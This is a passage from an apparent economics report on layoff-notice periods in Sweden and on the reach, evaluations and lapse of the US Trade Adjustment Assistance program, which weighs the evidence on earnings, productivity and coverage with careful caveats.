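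Cederlöf and colleagues think the difference may arise because the workers they studied had agreed to take money in place of notice, while Card and colleagues studied payments that the law required. Workers who accept such a deal probably expect little from searching for a job while still employed. If so, the Swedish estimates compare the effect of severance on people who had little use for notice with the effect of notice on people who had a lot of use for it, and they may overstate how differently the two would affect the same person.

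### Why it helps to search from a job

Workers with longer notice found jobs as quickly as the others and at higher pay, although they seem to have searched less. An extra month of notice reduced their contacts with the employment service by 8.7 percent, while their job-finding rate rose by a statistically insignificant 2.5 percent. Search was therefore about 12 percent more productive for people who still had a job (1.025 / 0.913 ≈ 1.12).

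That calculation may make the search of people still at work look more productive than it was. People must register with the employment service to collect unemployment benefits, so those still at work have less reason to contact it and may be searching in other ways. But the 12 percent ignores the better pay of the jobs they found, which makes it too low.

Cederlöf and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons using Sweden's labor force survey, which asks people how they look for work. The first followed people who were employed in some quarters and unemployed in others, so differences between people could not explain the result. Their search was 13 percent more productive when they had a job if the economists counted only whether they searched, and 25 percent more productive if they also counted how many methods they used.

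The second used rules that affect how much people search. Employed workers search less when they have longer notice. Unemployed workers search more when a cap on benefits leaves them with a smaller share of their old pay. Searching raised the chance of finding a job in the next month by 20.7 percentage points for employed workers and 16.1 points for unemployed workers, a ratio of 1.29. When search was measured by the number of methods used, the ratio was 1.19.

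Each method has flaws, but all of them yield an estimated advantage of between 12 and 29 percent. One plausible reason is that employers grow less willing to hire people the longer they have been unemployed, and workers on notice are still employed.

Even so, only about 30 percent of these employees were actively looking for a job after receiving notice, up from about 10 percent well before the layoff. Workers with more than three months' notice searched less in the first half year than those with shorter notice. These groups differ in age and length of service, but the pattern suggests that each extra month of notice adds less search than the one before. Notice may therefore be more effective when workers get help to start looking early.

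### What notice costs employers

Cederlöf and colleagues used revenue per worker in 3,218 layoffs to estimate how much less people produce while on notice. Each firm had gone at least two years without a layoff beforehand. They compared firms that laid off a similar share of their staff but whose departing workers stayed for different lengths of time. If notice lowers output, revenue per worker should fall further at firms where those workers stay longer.

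The firms that lose the most from notice may pay workers to leave early, which would hide part of the loss. The economists therefore also used the notice rules and Sweden's last-in, first-out rule, under which the newest employees usually go first, to predict how long workers would stay. The estimated loss was about 28 percent of a worker's normal output in the simple comparisons and about 46 percent in those based on the rules. The study uses the average, 37 percent. This figure is based on the whole firm's revenue, so it includes any effect on the colleagues who remain.

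A study of shops gives some idea of what happens during those months. *How Costly is Turnover?* (Kuhn and Yu, 2019) tracks daily sales at 118 menswear stores owned by one Chinese company. Workers who quit had to give two weeks' notice. Team sales fell by about 17 percent in the four days around the notice and by about 21 percent in the worker's last four days. Many of these teams had three members, so the 21 percent fall equals more than 60 percent of one person's sales.

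Kuhn and Yu attribute the early drop to the time colleagues spent finding a replacement, and the later one to weaker effort as the departure date approached. The later drop was larger in bigger teams and where colleagues' hours overlapped more, which suggests that low effort spreads. These workers chose to leave and gave only two weeks' notice. An employer that eliminates a job needs no replacement, so the later drop is more relevant to layoffs, and it may be larger among people who did not want to leave.

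Evidence on absence suggests that the cost of notice depends partly on how a job ends. In *Absenteeism in the Workplace*, Alfitian (2024) reports research on a retail chain, which later became a journal article with Timo Vogelsang. Absence rose sharply among dismissed workers around the time they received notice. It rose only moderately among those who resigned, mainly toward the end of their employment, and tended to fall among those who had agreed with the employer to part. People who agree to leave may differ from those who are dismissed, so the agreement itself may not explain the drop.

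The other cost in the model is delay. In the Swedish data, employers who owed longer notice hardly gave it any earlier, so jobs ended later. Cederlöf and colleagues count the whole extra 1.3 months at the old firm as delay. To estimate how delay affects earnings in new jobs, they looked at 862 workplaces with two layoffs a few months apart. Under the last-in, first-out rule, the first worker to go in the second layoff had narrowly missed being included in the first. Workers in that position left about 4.1 months later and lost 1.21 months of earnings in new jobs as a result, or 0.29 months of earnings for each month of delay.

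The study can then set gains against losses, measured in months of pay per worker:

| | Months of pay |
|---|---|
| Workers' earnings gain, without severance | +1.16 |
| Lower output on notice (37% of 1.32 months) | −0.49 |
| Delay (0.29 for each of 1.32 months) | −0.38 |
| Net effect on output | +0.29 |

The calculation leaves out severance, which moves money from employer to worker without adding to output.

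The net gain is small and uncertain. With a standard error of 0.35, it could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.4 months' pay to a gain of 1.0. It also depends on averaging the two kinds of productivity estimate. If notice lowers output by 46 percent, as the more careful comparisons suggest, the gain shrinks to about 0.17 months' pay. *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity* (2024), a summary from the Institute for International Economic Studies, where one of the four economists works, says the long-term gains more than make up for employers' losses. The estimates are too uncertain to state this so firmly, though they do make it unlikely that longer notice did great damage to output in these layoffs.

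The government probably gained too. Higher output would bring in extra taxes worth 0.17 months' pay per worker, and shorter unemployment would save benefits worth 0.24 months, though the total of 0.41 months is also imprecise. None of these figures includes effects on hiring. If employers cannot offset the cost of notice with lower wages, they may hire fewer people, and a firm already in trouble may struggle to pay the extra wages.

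### How far the results carry over

The workers in the study were aged 52 to 58, and those who qualified for longer notice had been with their employer for at least ten years. Cederlöf and colleagues warn that such workers may gain more from notice than others. The sample is also less typical of office work than "white-collar" suggests. About a third of the workers came from manufacturing and a quarter from transport, only 1 percent worked in financial services, and 38 percent had a college education.

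They already had almost seven months' notice on average, compared with the 60 days that US federal law requires. The study therefore shows the effect of extending an already long notice period, not what a worker would gain from a first or third month, and the search data give some reason to think that early months are worth more. The study also contains no bankruptcies or layoffs of fewer than five people, so it offers no evidence on firms that collapse or offices that cut jobs a few at a time.

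For AI policy, the largest gap in the study is that it doesn't show how longer notice would work when many firms cut the same occupation at once. It compares workers just under and just over 55 who look for jobs in the same market. If the older worker gets a good job that the younger one would otherwise have taken, the comparison shows a gain from longer notice, although the two together are no better off. If every laid-off bookkeeper in a region got longer notice, they would all start searching early for the same openings, and none would have a head start on the others. They would still collect the extra months of pay, however few employers were hiring, but the gain in starting wages could shrink or disappear.

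## Who Trade Adjustment Assistance reached

Longer notice gives displaced workers time and pay, but it does not train them for a new occupation when their own is shrinking. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was meant to provide that training to people who lost jobs to foreign trade. Evaluations disagree about how much TAA raised their earnings, but it is clearer that the program reached few workers for most of its history.

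### From layoff to benefits

Workers had to qualify for TAA as a group. Those who had lost their jobs, or expected to, first petitioned the Department of Labor, or had a union, their employer or a state agency do it for them. Federal investigators then decided whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses (Congressional Research Service, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*, 2023). If they found that it had, the department certified the group, and each member could apply to the state for benefits.

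Most TAA money went to workers who trained. TAA paid for the course and, once a worker's unemployment insurance ran out, continued the same weekly payment during training. Unemployment insurance and TAA payments together could last up to 130 weeks, with the last 13 only for people who needed them to finish a course. In some cases, a worker could get a waiver of the training requirement and receive the payments without enrolling. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could choose wage insurance instead. TAA also offered job counseling and help with moving costs.

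Many participants received only counseling or other employment services. In fiscal 2021, 95 percent received these services, 51 percent received training, 11 percent received wage insurance, and less than 1 percent received an allowance for moving or for a distant job search. Those who trained received an average of $13,000 in training and $23,000 in income support, according to the Labor Department fact sheet *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024). Earlier public programs had typically spent around $3,000 per person.

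### Coverage from 1962 to 2010

Congress created TAA in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, in part to win labor's support for lower tariffs. Workers originally had to show that a trade agreement had caused imports to rise and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. In more than six years, none of the 26 petitions filed met that test, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. The first approvals came in November 1969.

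The Trade Act of 1974 made the test much easier to meet. It dropped the link to tariff cuts and required only that imports had contributed importantly to the layoffs (Aho and Bayard 1984, *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*). It also gave officials 60 days to decide. The government certified 1.3 million workers from 1975 through 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980.

Those numbers overstate how many displaced workers the program helped. The research firm Mathematica surveyed recipients in the late 1970s and found that most had been on temporary layoff and had gone back to their old industry, sometimes to the same job. TAA may have encouraged such layoffs. Employers who lay off more people pay higher unemployment insurance taxes, but TAA came out of general revenue, so it cost the employer nothing.

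The expansion ended abruptly in 1981, when Congress cut the payments at President Reagan's request and his administration judged petitions more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Far fewer workers applied, and one expert suspected that many believed the program no longer existed.

Congress later extended coverage, in the 1990s to workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada and in 2002 to those who made components for products that faced import competition. Service workers became eligible only in 2009, so for most of TAA's history a call center employee whose job moved abroad would generally not have qualified. With the wider rules and a deep recession, the department certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal 2010, the most since 1980.

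### The lapse in 2022

The 2015 law that last renewed TAA also set dates for shrinking and then closing it. In July 2021 service workers lost eligibility again, as did most workers whose jobs had moved to countries without a US free trade agreement, such as China. A year later the department had to stop certifying anyone. Even workers it had already certified got nothing if their jobs had not ended by then. This excluded about 1,900 people at Electrolux in Tennessee.

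Workers kept filing petitions after the law stopped allowing investigations, and by December 2024, 995 petitions covering about 150,000 workers were waiting. They included petitions for 956 workers at Google and 599 at Intuit, both in California, though no one has investigated whether trade cost these workers their jobs. By March 2026 the backlog had grown to nearly 200,000 workers, according to *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2026).

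The program was still closed to new groups in September 2026, when the Department of Labor stated on its website that it could not accept petitions or rule on them. Sánchez's House bill, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), would renew TAA for seven years, but it had not left the Ways and Means Committee.

TAA now serves only people certified before the program lapsed, who keep a lifetime right to training. Its annual funding fell from $790 million in 2017 to $47 million in 2026. The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $28.8 million, mostly to keep local offices able to serve certified workers who may seek help.

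### Reach against need

The surge in imports from China in the early 2000s was the kind of shock TAA was meant for. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that it eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth reports that from 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

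These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a total over several years and the others are annual. But even if the 2 million losses were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to 200,000 a year. TAA covered about two thirds of that number and trained less than a quarter, and its totals also include workers hurt by imports from other countries. But jobs can be lost without layoffs, since employers can also shrink by not replacing people who leave.

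Refusals explain only part of the gap. GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007) found that the department approved about two thirds of petitions in those years. If the refused groups were as large as the approved ones, approving every petition would have raised coverage to about 195,000 workers a year, but it would not have helped workers for whom nobody filed a petition.

It also would not have helped the majority of certified workers, who never enrolled. Some presumably found jobs quickly and did not need training. Others could not find a good course or did not think one was worth the lost wages. The number of certified workers is therefore a poor measure of how many received help that could change their prospects.

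### Why proof of cause made TAA slow and narrow

To get help, workers needed someone to suspect that trade had caused their layoff, know that TAA existed and file a petition. Unions often did this for their members, but GAO's *Certifying Workers for Adjustment Assistance* (1977) found that most nonunion workers did not know about the program. Employers could also file, but TAA did not require them to.

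The investigation was a further obstacle because officials had to decide which imported products competed with what the workers made, and whether those imports mattered enough. The 1977 review found that the criteria were vague and the rulings inconsistent. Fifteen years later the GAO reported that, because of flawed investigations, many workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition were still not getting help. Some investigators approved petitions far more readily than others did in the same industry. The economist Benjamin Hyman later used this difference to measure TAA's effects.

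Congress tried to speed up the process in 2002 by shortening the time for a decision from 60 to 40 days, according to GAO testimony. But that deadline covered only the federal investigation, not the time it took for someone to file a petition or for the state to reach and enroll certified workers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth says that workers often waited months or years after a layoff for their first help from TAA, though it gives no average.

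In principle, workers could have avoided much of that wait, because they could petition as soon as they were threatened with a layoff. A union that filed on the day its members received 60 days' notice could have had a decision before their last day at work. But few displaced workers get that much notice, and even fewer have a union ready to file.

Delay probably reduced the value of the help as well. The Department of Labor reports that workers who started training sooner after a layoff were more likely to complete it and find work. More motivated workers may enroll sooner, so this pattern does not prove that starting early caused the better results. But it fits the evidence that workers lose more earnings after long spells without a job.

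In 2007 Congress considered a proposal under which three certified petitions from an industry within 180 days would have triggered an investigation of the whole industry. If the investigation found that trade had harmed the industry, workers in any later layoff there would have qualified automatically, without having to prove that trade caused it. In testimony also titled *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, the GAO estimated that this might double the number of eligible workers. Some of the added workers would have lost their jobs for reasons other than trade, so the estimate does not show that TAA was missing half of the people it was meant for.

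The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that officials worried too much about helping the wrong people and too little about leaving out workers who should have received aid. The first worry had some basis in the 1970s, when some payments went to workers on temporary layoff. But a stricter test of whether imports caused the layoff was a poor remedy, because imports can cause temporary layoffs too. Requiring that the job loss be permanent would have addressed the problem directly.

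### The case for a trade-only program

One argument for treating workers displaced by trade differently from other unemployed workers is that the harm from trade is concentrated, often in towns where many laid-off workers compete for few openings. In the 1970s, TAA recipients did not seem to lose more earnings than other unemployed workers, so Aho and Bayard saw little economic reason to treat them differently. Later research on Chinese imports supports the argument better, because it found unusually severe damage to the affected places and people.

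But TAA did little for those places. A program of loans and grants for communities that lost jobs after the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million in total and took more than three years to start paying out.

Another argument for TAA is that it is fair. If the government lowers tariffs to benefit the whole country, it arguably owes something to the workers who lose their jobs as a result. Aho and Bayard thought this argument weakened in 1974, when TAA began to cover job losses from any rise in imports, even one not caused by a tariff cut. If the government must compensate people for changes it merely failed to prevent, it would owe the same to workers displaced by new technology or a domestic competitor.

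They considered the political argument the best of the three. Workers who expect to lose from trade can block agreements that would benefit the country, and generous help may persuade them not to. Three later studies, all described by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, support this:

- Yotam Margalit (2011) found that in the 2004 presidential election, job losses cost the incumbent party more votes when foreign competition had caused them. The effect was larger where the government had turned down a greater share of the workers who applied for TAA.
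- Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc (2021) used 25 years of data and found fewer requests for tariff protection from counties with a stronger record of successful TAA petitions. Rejected petitions had no such effect.
- Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You (2021) found that Donald Trump, who campaigned against existing trade deals, won a somewhat smaller share of the 2016 vote in counties with higher TAA approval rates.

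None of these studies assigned approvals at random, so other differences between counties could explain part of the pattern. Strong unions, for example, might both win more petitions and turn out more votes against Trump. Margalit checked one such explanation and found that officials had not refused more petitions in Democratic-leaning counties. A high approval rate should also mean that trade caused a larger share of local layoffs, which would normally make voters more hostile to trade, so the softer opposition in those counties is more striking.

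If certification did soften opposition, TAA's narrow reach limited that benefit too. Margalit's result suggests that a program that invites people to apply and then refuses them may leave them angrier than one that approves them, although the result cannot show whether the refusal itself caused the anger.

The political case may also be weaker for other causes of job loss. Aho and Bayard thought voters might regard foreign competition as more unfair than labor-saving technology. They also thought workers in import-competing industries had unusual influence because many belonged to unions and a few large firms dominated their industries.

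## The 2012 federal evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Early evaluations suggested that TAA did little for the workers who got into it, which would make its narrow reach matter less. Studies published in 1981 and the 1990s found that its training raised earnings slightly or not at all. Decker and Corson (1995), cited in Barnette and Park's *Skill Overshooting in Job Training with the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2020), studied people in the program around 1988. They found that participants' new jobs paid about 76 percent of their old wages and that training had no significant effect on their later earnings. But this research, first published in 1993, was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile gain. White House budget officials noted in the early 2000s that the Department of Labor had not evaluated the program's effects since that research.

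In 2004 the Department of Labor hired two research firms, Social Policy Research Associates and Mathematica, to evaluate Trade Adjustment Assistance on a larger scale. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) reported the main results.

### Participants and their matches

Everyone in a certified group had a right to TAA, so the evaluators could not assign places by lottery. The participants they studied came from 26 states, and most had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. The evaluators matched them with manufacturing workers from the same areas who had claimed unemployment insurance (UI) at about the same time but did not qualify for TAA. The first round of matching used official records of age, sex, race and past earnings. A second round added survey answers on schooling, hourly pay, years in the job, union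 membership and whether the worker expected to be called back.

About half of the eligible workers counted as participants, meaning they had received training, income support or another substantial benefit. The final survey reached 2,054 of them and 1,796 comparison workers, but only about 2,400 people in all had fourth-year earnings data.

TAA led more people to train. Two thirds of participants took a course, against 27 percent of the comparison group. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, while the comparison group spent six. By the end of the study, 51 percent of participants had earned a certificate or degree since losing their jobs, compared with 21 percent of the others.

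### Four years of work and pay

The extra training had not paid off by the end of the study. Earnings here are in 2006 dollars:

| Year after job loss | Weeks worked, participants | Weeks worked, comparison group | Earnings, participants | Earnings, comparison group | Earnings gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 25.5 | $3,053 | $15,728 | −$12,674 |
| Second | 18.9 | 37.8 | $9,574 | $22,561 | −$12,987 |
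| Third | 28.1 | 37.1 | $13,548 | $20,999 | −$7,451 |
| Fourth | 33.0 | 35.0 | $15,917 | $19,189 | −$3,273 |

Over the whole period, participants earned about $37,000 less than the comparison group. Most of that loss came in the first two years, when many of them were in class. By the fourth year they worked almost as many weeks as the comparison group, and the remaining difference could be due to chance, but they still earned 17 percent less.

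Part of the reason was lower hourly pay. Participants' first new jobs paid $1.50 an hour less than the comparison group's, though the gap had narrowed to about 80 cents by the fourth year. Participants took an average of 86 weeks to find those first jobs, while the comparison group took 36. They had also changed industry and occupation more often.

These averages combine people who trained with people who only collected income support. Participants who had taken TAA-funded training were as likely as their matches to have a job in the final quarter, but earned $569 less over those three months. Those who had received only income support were 9 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned $1,274 less.

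The workers who trained and those who didn't had different prospects to begin with. Each group had its own set of matches, and 73 percent of the trainees' matches had a job in the final quarter, compared with 60 percent of the other group's. Some of those who skipped training were also about to retire. The results therefore don't show that the workers who skipped training would have caught up if they had trained.

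Results also differed greatly by age. Participants under 30 lost the most at first, because more of them trained and they gave up better chances of work. By the middle of the third year, they had caught up with their matches in employment and quarterly earnings. Participants aged 60 and over had still not caught up in the final quarter, when they earned $1,347 less than their matches, who earned only about $2,000. One reason was that more participants retired. By the last interview, 19 percent of participants aged 50 and over had retired, compared with 14 percent of the comparison group.

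The result for the youngest group is less reliable than it looks. Their quarterly shortfalls in the fourth year add up to about $900, but the evaluation reports an annual shortfall of $4,945. Only 99 participants under 30 had fourth-year data. However, the results for trainees show a similar pattern by age, with those under 40 working seven weeks more than their matches in the fourth year.

Workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks to qualify for wage insurance, so everyone who received it had already found work. These workers seemed to do far better than anyone else. In the first quarter after losing their jobs, 79 percent of them were employed, compared with 55 percent of their matches. The evaluators said they had serious doubts about this comparison.

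### The loss of $53,802 per participant

*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), which summarizes the whole project, estimates that TAA produced a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. That loss is much larger than the amount the government spent on each person. It combines a loss of $26,837 for the participant with a loss of about $26,965 for everyone else.

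The evaluators measured the main potential benefit, extra output, by participants' wages and fringe benefits. Because participants earned less than the comparison group, this estimate was large and negative. The evaluators also counted as benefits any savings on UI, other public assistance and training outside TAA. The costs were income support, training, travel and moving allowances, wage insurance, a tax credit for health insurance, and administration.

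Income support costs taxpayers as much as it gives participants, so it cancels out for society as a whole. Most of the $53,802 loss therefore comes from participants working less or for lower pay. Their lost earnings of $37,000 equal about 70 percent of it, before any adjustment for fringe benefits or the timing of the losses. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013) also attributes the loss to the long time participants spent in the program without working and their lower wages afterward.

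The participants' own loss also came from lower earnings. Over the first three years, they received nearly $11,000 more than the comparison group in UI and TAA income support but earned $37,000 less. This left them about $26,000 behind, close to the official figure.

The calculation stops after four years, so it includes nearly all the cost of training and none of the gains that might come later. D'Amico and Schochet calculated that participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement to break even.

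That is about 11 percent of what the comparison group earned in the fourth year. Displaced workers in Washington State gained about that much from a year of community college, so the target is not unrealistic for participants who trained. But participants were earning $3,273 less than their matches, and a third of them had not trained. To break even, the average participant would have had to move from behind the comparison group to about 11 percent ahead, an improvement of about $5,400 a year, and keep that lead for perhaps two decades. This would recover only the participants' share of the loss, about half. Recovering all of it would take a lead roughly twice as large.

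The total also leaves out TAA's possible effect on trade policy. D'Amico and Schochet argue that if the program helped even modestly to get trade agreements passed, its benefits would exceed its costs. They did not measure that effect, and their argument is not evidence that TAA helps people return to work.

### Did the recession spoil the results?

About half of the trainees finished their courses after the recession began in December 2007, while most comparison workers had found jobs before then. Schochet and colleagues concede that this may have hidden some of the value of training, and they checked by splitting the sample by when people had claimed unemployment insurance.

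Participants who filed claims before 2006 were still well behind the comparison workers in the fourth year, but there was no gap in employment or earnings among people who filed in 2006 or later. Participants did about equally well in both groups. The difference came entirely from the comparison workers, who did better if they had lost their jobs early enough to settle into new ones before the economy worsened.

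The fourth-year loss therefore seems to reflect bad timing as well as the quality of the training. But the later participants did no better than their matches, so separating them from the earlier participants does not reveal a gain. The evaluators say they cannot tell whether training would have produced gains in a stronger economy.

In theory, a recession can also make training a better investment, because trainees give up less pay. Heinrich and Mueser tested this idea in *Training Program Impacts and the Onset of the Great Recession* (2014), using data on people in Missouri who entered TAA or one of two general training programs between July 2007 and June 2010. They compared trainees with people who had similar work histories and lived in similar labor markets, but had only sought job search help or claimed UI. They found limited evidence that training was more valuable in the recession.

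Earlier studies that they review reached different conclusions about how the job market affects the gains from training. Norwegian trainees gained more when jobs were plentiful after the course, while West German trainees gained more if they had started when unemployment was high. Both results make sense if the best time to train is during a slump that ends before the course does. Many of the workers in the federal evaluation instead gave up work in a healthy job market and returned to a bad one.

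### Were the matched workers better placed?

Participants might also have done worse than the comparison workers even without TAA. About 28 percent of participants had lost their jobs more than 90 days before officials certified their group. Some of them may have turned to the program because they had looked for work and failed to find it.

Schochet and colleagues tried several ways of removing such differences. They left out participants who had lost their jobs before certification, left out workers recalled by their old employer, and matched workers on how fast their industries were shrinking. In each case the results hardly changed. Official wage records for the first three years also gave results similar to the survey's.

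These checks address particular explanations, but they still depend on what the records and surveys captured. A different kind of check compared eligible workers who had not taken part in TAA with their own matches. If the most employable people had found jobs and skipped the program, these nonparticipants should have worked and earned more than their matches. Over two years, they worked and earned about the same. This counts against a large bias, unless workers displaced by trade had worse prospects as a group than other manufacturing workers, in which case the two differences could have canceled out.

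The check that mattered most compared participants only with people who had used up their UI. The picture then improves considerably:

| | All UI claimants | Only people who used up UI |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in weeks worked, fourth year | −2.0 | +3.3 |
| Difference in earnings, fourth year | −$3,273 | −$146 |
| Extra yearly earnings needed to break even | $2,124 | $757 |

Summed over the four years, participants' lost earnings shrink from about $37,000 to $14,000. Trainees are also 11 percentage points more likely to have a job in the final quarter.

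But this comparison probably favors TAA too much. More than 80 percent of participants used up their UI, against 45 percent of the original comparison group, and many participants did so because they were in class. The people they are compared with here had often searched for months without finding work. The evaluators treat this estimate as an upper limit and consider it plausible that the true effect lies between the two estimates.

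The estimates range from a substantial loss of earnings to no loss, and neither end shows a gain within four years. Benjamin Hyman, who used differences between investigators instead of matching, later found that TAA raised earnings. His result is a further reason to suspect that the matched workers had advantages the surveys missed.

### Was four years long enough?

The evaluators are most willing to concede that the study may have ended too soon. The average trainee spent about a year and a half in training, and 8 percent of participants were still taking a course in the final quarter. For many people, the fourth year was one of their first back at work.

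Participants in other federal training programs overtook their comparison groups sooner. In an experiment on an earlier general program under the Job Training Partnership Act, the gains appeared within 30 months. But that study measured time from when people applied for help, while the TAA evaluation measured it from when they lost their jobs, often months before they entered the program.

During the fourth year, the last in the study, the trainees' quarterly earnings shortfall fell from $1,063 to $569. At that pace it would have disappeared within another year, although the study cannot show whether the trainees would then have earned more than the comparison group. For participants who received only income support, the shortfall fell only slightly, from $1,376 to $1,274. A longer study might therefore have reached a different conclusion about training, but probably not about income support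 alone.

### Who trained, and for what

Training looks better in comparisons among TAA participants, at least for finding work. Marcal (2001) found that trainees were 12 percent more likely to find a job than participants who had not trained, but earned no more. Reynolds and Palatucci (2012) compared participants with similar displaced workers from a national survey and found no overall gain from the program, but found that trainees were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to be employed than other beneficiaries.

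In a Heritage Foundation summary, David Muhlhausen (2013) argues that Congress should let TAA expire because neither study found that the program raised pay. The employment results also deserve some weight, but they probably overstate the effect of training. States could excuse people from training if they were within two years of retirement, so the untrained group included some people who had little intention of working again.

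Among people who had trained for an occupation and were working in the fourth year, only 37 percent worked in the field they had trained for. The share was above half for those who had trained as nurses or other health practitioners, production workers or drivers. It was about a third for office and administrative support, the most common field the evaluation lists. Trainees who worked in their field earned about as much per hour as their matches. That is encouraging, but the most capable trainees may have been the most likely to get such jobs.

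Barnette and Park asked whether people gained by training for a more skilled occupation. They used records on about 320,000 TAA participants from 1998 to 2007 and looked for trainees who had chosen an occupation in which the average worker had at least one more year of schooling than they did. They then matched these trainees with others who had not. This comparison avoids some of the selection problem because everyone in it had chosen to train, but it cannot show whether training was better than going straight back to work.

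In the first three quarters after leaving the program, the more ambitious trainees earned the equivalent of $615 a year more but were 1.9 percentage points less likely to have found a job. If the $615 applies only to people with jobs, the two effects nearly cancel out. About 77 percent of participants found work, at an average of $26,798 a year, or roughly $20,600 for each person who left the program, employed or not. Raising average pay by $615 and lowering the share with jobs by 1.9 points gives nearly the same amount per person.

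The average combines very different results for men and women. Women who trained for a more skilled occupation earned $1,443 a year more and were about as likely to find work. Men earned only $173 more and were 3.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Trainees in rural areas earned $1,080 more and were no less likely to have a job. These estimates rely on incomplete records, since only 57 percent of trainees had a usable code for the occupation they trained for. They also cover less than a year after the program, which is too short to show whether a more skilled occupation led to faster raises later.

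## Trade Adjustment Assistance measured through lenient and strict investigators

The 2012 evaluation matched people who used Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) with people who did not, but the two groups may still have had different prospects. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) instead uses differences between federal investigators, some of whom approved far more petitions than others, so chance partly decided which workers got help. It concludes that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years.

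The Census Bureau issued a new version four years later, Hyman (2022), also titled *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, with the same main results. No journal had published the study by April 2025, according to *Details about Benjamin Gabriel Hyman*, a page on EconPapers, an online index of economics research.

### Chance in the approval process

The Department of Labor in Washington assigns each petition to an investigator, who decides whether trade caused the layoffs. The department told Hyman that it chooses investigators mainly by how busy they are, and partly by their experience with the company or industry.

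Hyman measured an investigator's leniency as their approval rate on all the other cases in their career. Because some investigators specialize, he compared workers within narrowly defined industries and adjusted for how many cases from the industry each investigator had handled.

An investigator's leniency strongly predicted approval, a link economists call the first stage. If one investigator approved 10 more of every 100 other cases than a colleague did, petitions assigned to the first investigator were about 6 percentage points more likely to be approved. The first-stage F-statistic was between 27 and 33, well above the usual minimum of 10 and far above the values for the state notice laws. As in the earlier example, dividing the difference in later earnings by the difference in approval rates gives the effect of approval.

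### The workers and the test of random assignment

Hyman matched petitions to Census earnings records for 1990 to 2011 from 24 states and the District of Columbia, but not Michigan, Ohio or Wisconsin. The matched sample has 4,700 workplaces, about 13 percent of those with petitions in the period, and mostly represents stand-alone factories in rural areas.

The full sample has about 287,000 workers aged 22 to 65 who had earned less than $50,000 a year and lost their jobs in the year before the decision on their petition. Hyman left out later layoffs because an employer that knows its workers qualify for TAA may lay off more of them. The main results cover the 177,000 workers with at least two years of earnings at or above the full-time minimum wage. They had earned about $26,900 a year before the layoff.

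If chance decided who got a lenient investigator, leniency should be unrelated to workers' traits. Lenient and strict investigators were about equally likely to receive petitions filed by companies, which were 22 percentage points more likely to succeed than those filed by state career centers. Within industries, the recorded traits together did not predict leniency (p = 0.18). They did before Hyman adjusted for industry (p = 0.04), so the study depends on that adjustment. He also estimated the effect of approval on earnings before the layoff, which should be zero, and found a statistically insignificant $334 a year.

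These results support the design, though the test for the three years just before the decision came close to failing, with a p-value of 0.10. The method also assumes that investigators affected workers' earnings only by approving or refusing TAA. No test can confirm this, but it is hard to see how else they would have affected earnings.

### Ten years of earnings

The table gives the estimated effect of approval on annual earnings, in 2010 dollars. Year 0 is the year of the decision, and the last column adds up the yearly effects.

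| Year | Effect on earnings | Standard error | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$8,117 | $4,376 | −$8,117 |
| 1 | −$2,658 | $4,298 | −$10,776 |
| 2 | $6,350 | $4,790 | −$4,425 |
| 3 | $9,259 | $5,885 | $4,834 |
| 4 | $8,715 | $4,781 | $13,549 |
| 5 | $7,187 | $3,692 | $20,736 |
| 6 | $8,375 | $3,790 | $29,110 |
| 7 | $7,948 | $3,871 | $37,059 |
| 8 | $4,845 | $2,808 | $41,904 |
| 9 | $5,013 | $2,735 | $46,917 |
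| 10 | $979 | $1,421 | $47,896 |

Approved workers earned almost $11,000 less than comparable denied workers over the first two years, but caught up by year 3. By year 10 they were about $48,000 ahead in cumulative earnings, net of the early losses, a total Hyman puts at about $50,000. The yearly gain had nearly disappeared by then.

The yearly estimates are imprecise, and only the gains in years 6 and 7 are statistically significant at the usual level. Hyman's single estimate for years 2 to 10 is $10,256 a year, with a confidence interval from about $300 to $20,200. This estimate is larger than the one for any individual year, so the yearly figures are the more cautious guide.

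The $50,000 is the study's estimate of the gain for workers whose group won approval, whether or not they enrolled in training, because the records do not show who trained. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth describes it as a gain for workers who retrained, which is an inference. The early loss of earnings is consistent with workers being in class, but that explanation is also an inference.

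The results are harder to believe at face value because only about a quarter to a half of approved workers take part, according to different estimates. If half took part and approval did nothing for the rest, participants would have gained about $13,000 a year in years 2 to 10, nearly half of their old pay. A year of community college raised displaced workers' earnings in Washington State by only 9 to 13 percent. More of these workers than usual may have taken part, or the true effect may be nearer the bottom of the margin of error.

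### More work or better pay

Hyman attributes about a third of the $50,000 gain to higher wages and the rest to more time in work. In years 2 to 10, approved workers were employed for 0.64 more quarters a year. He multiplied this by nine years and by $5,867, the average quarterly earnings of workers whose petitions failed. The result, about $33,800, is 67 percent of the gain, which leaves 33 percent for wages.

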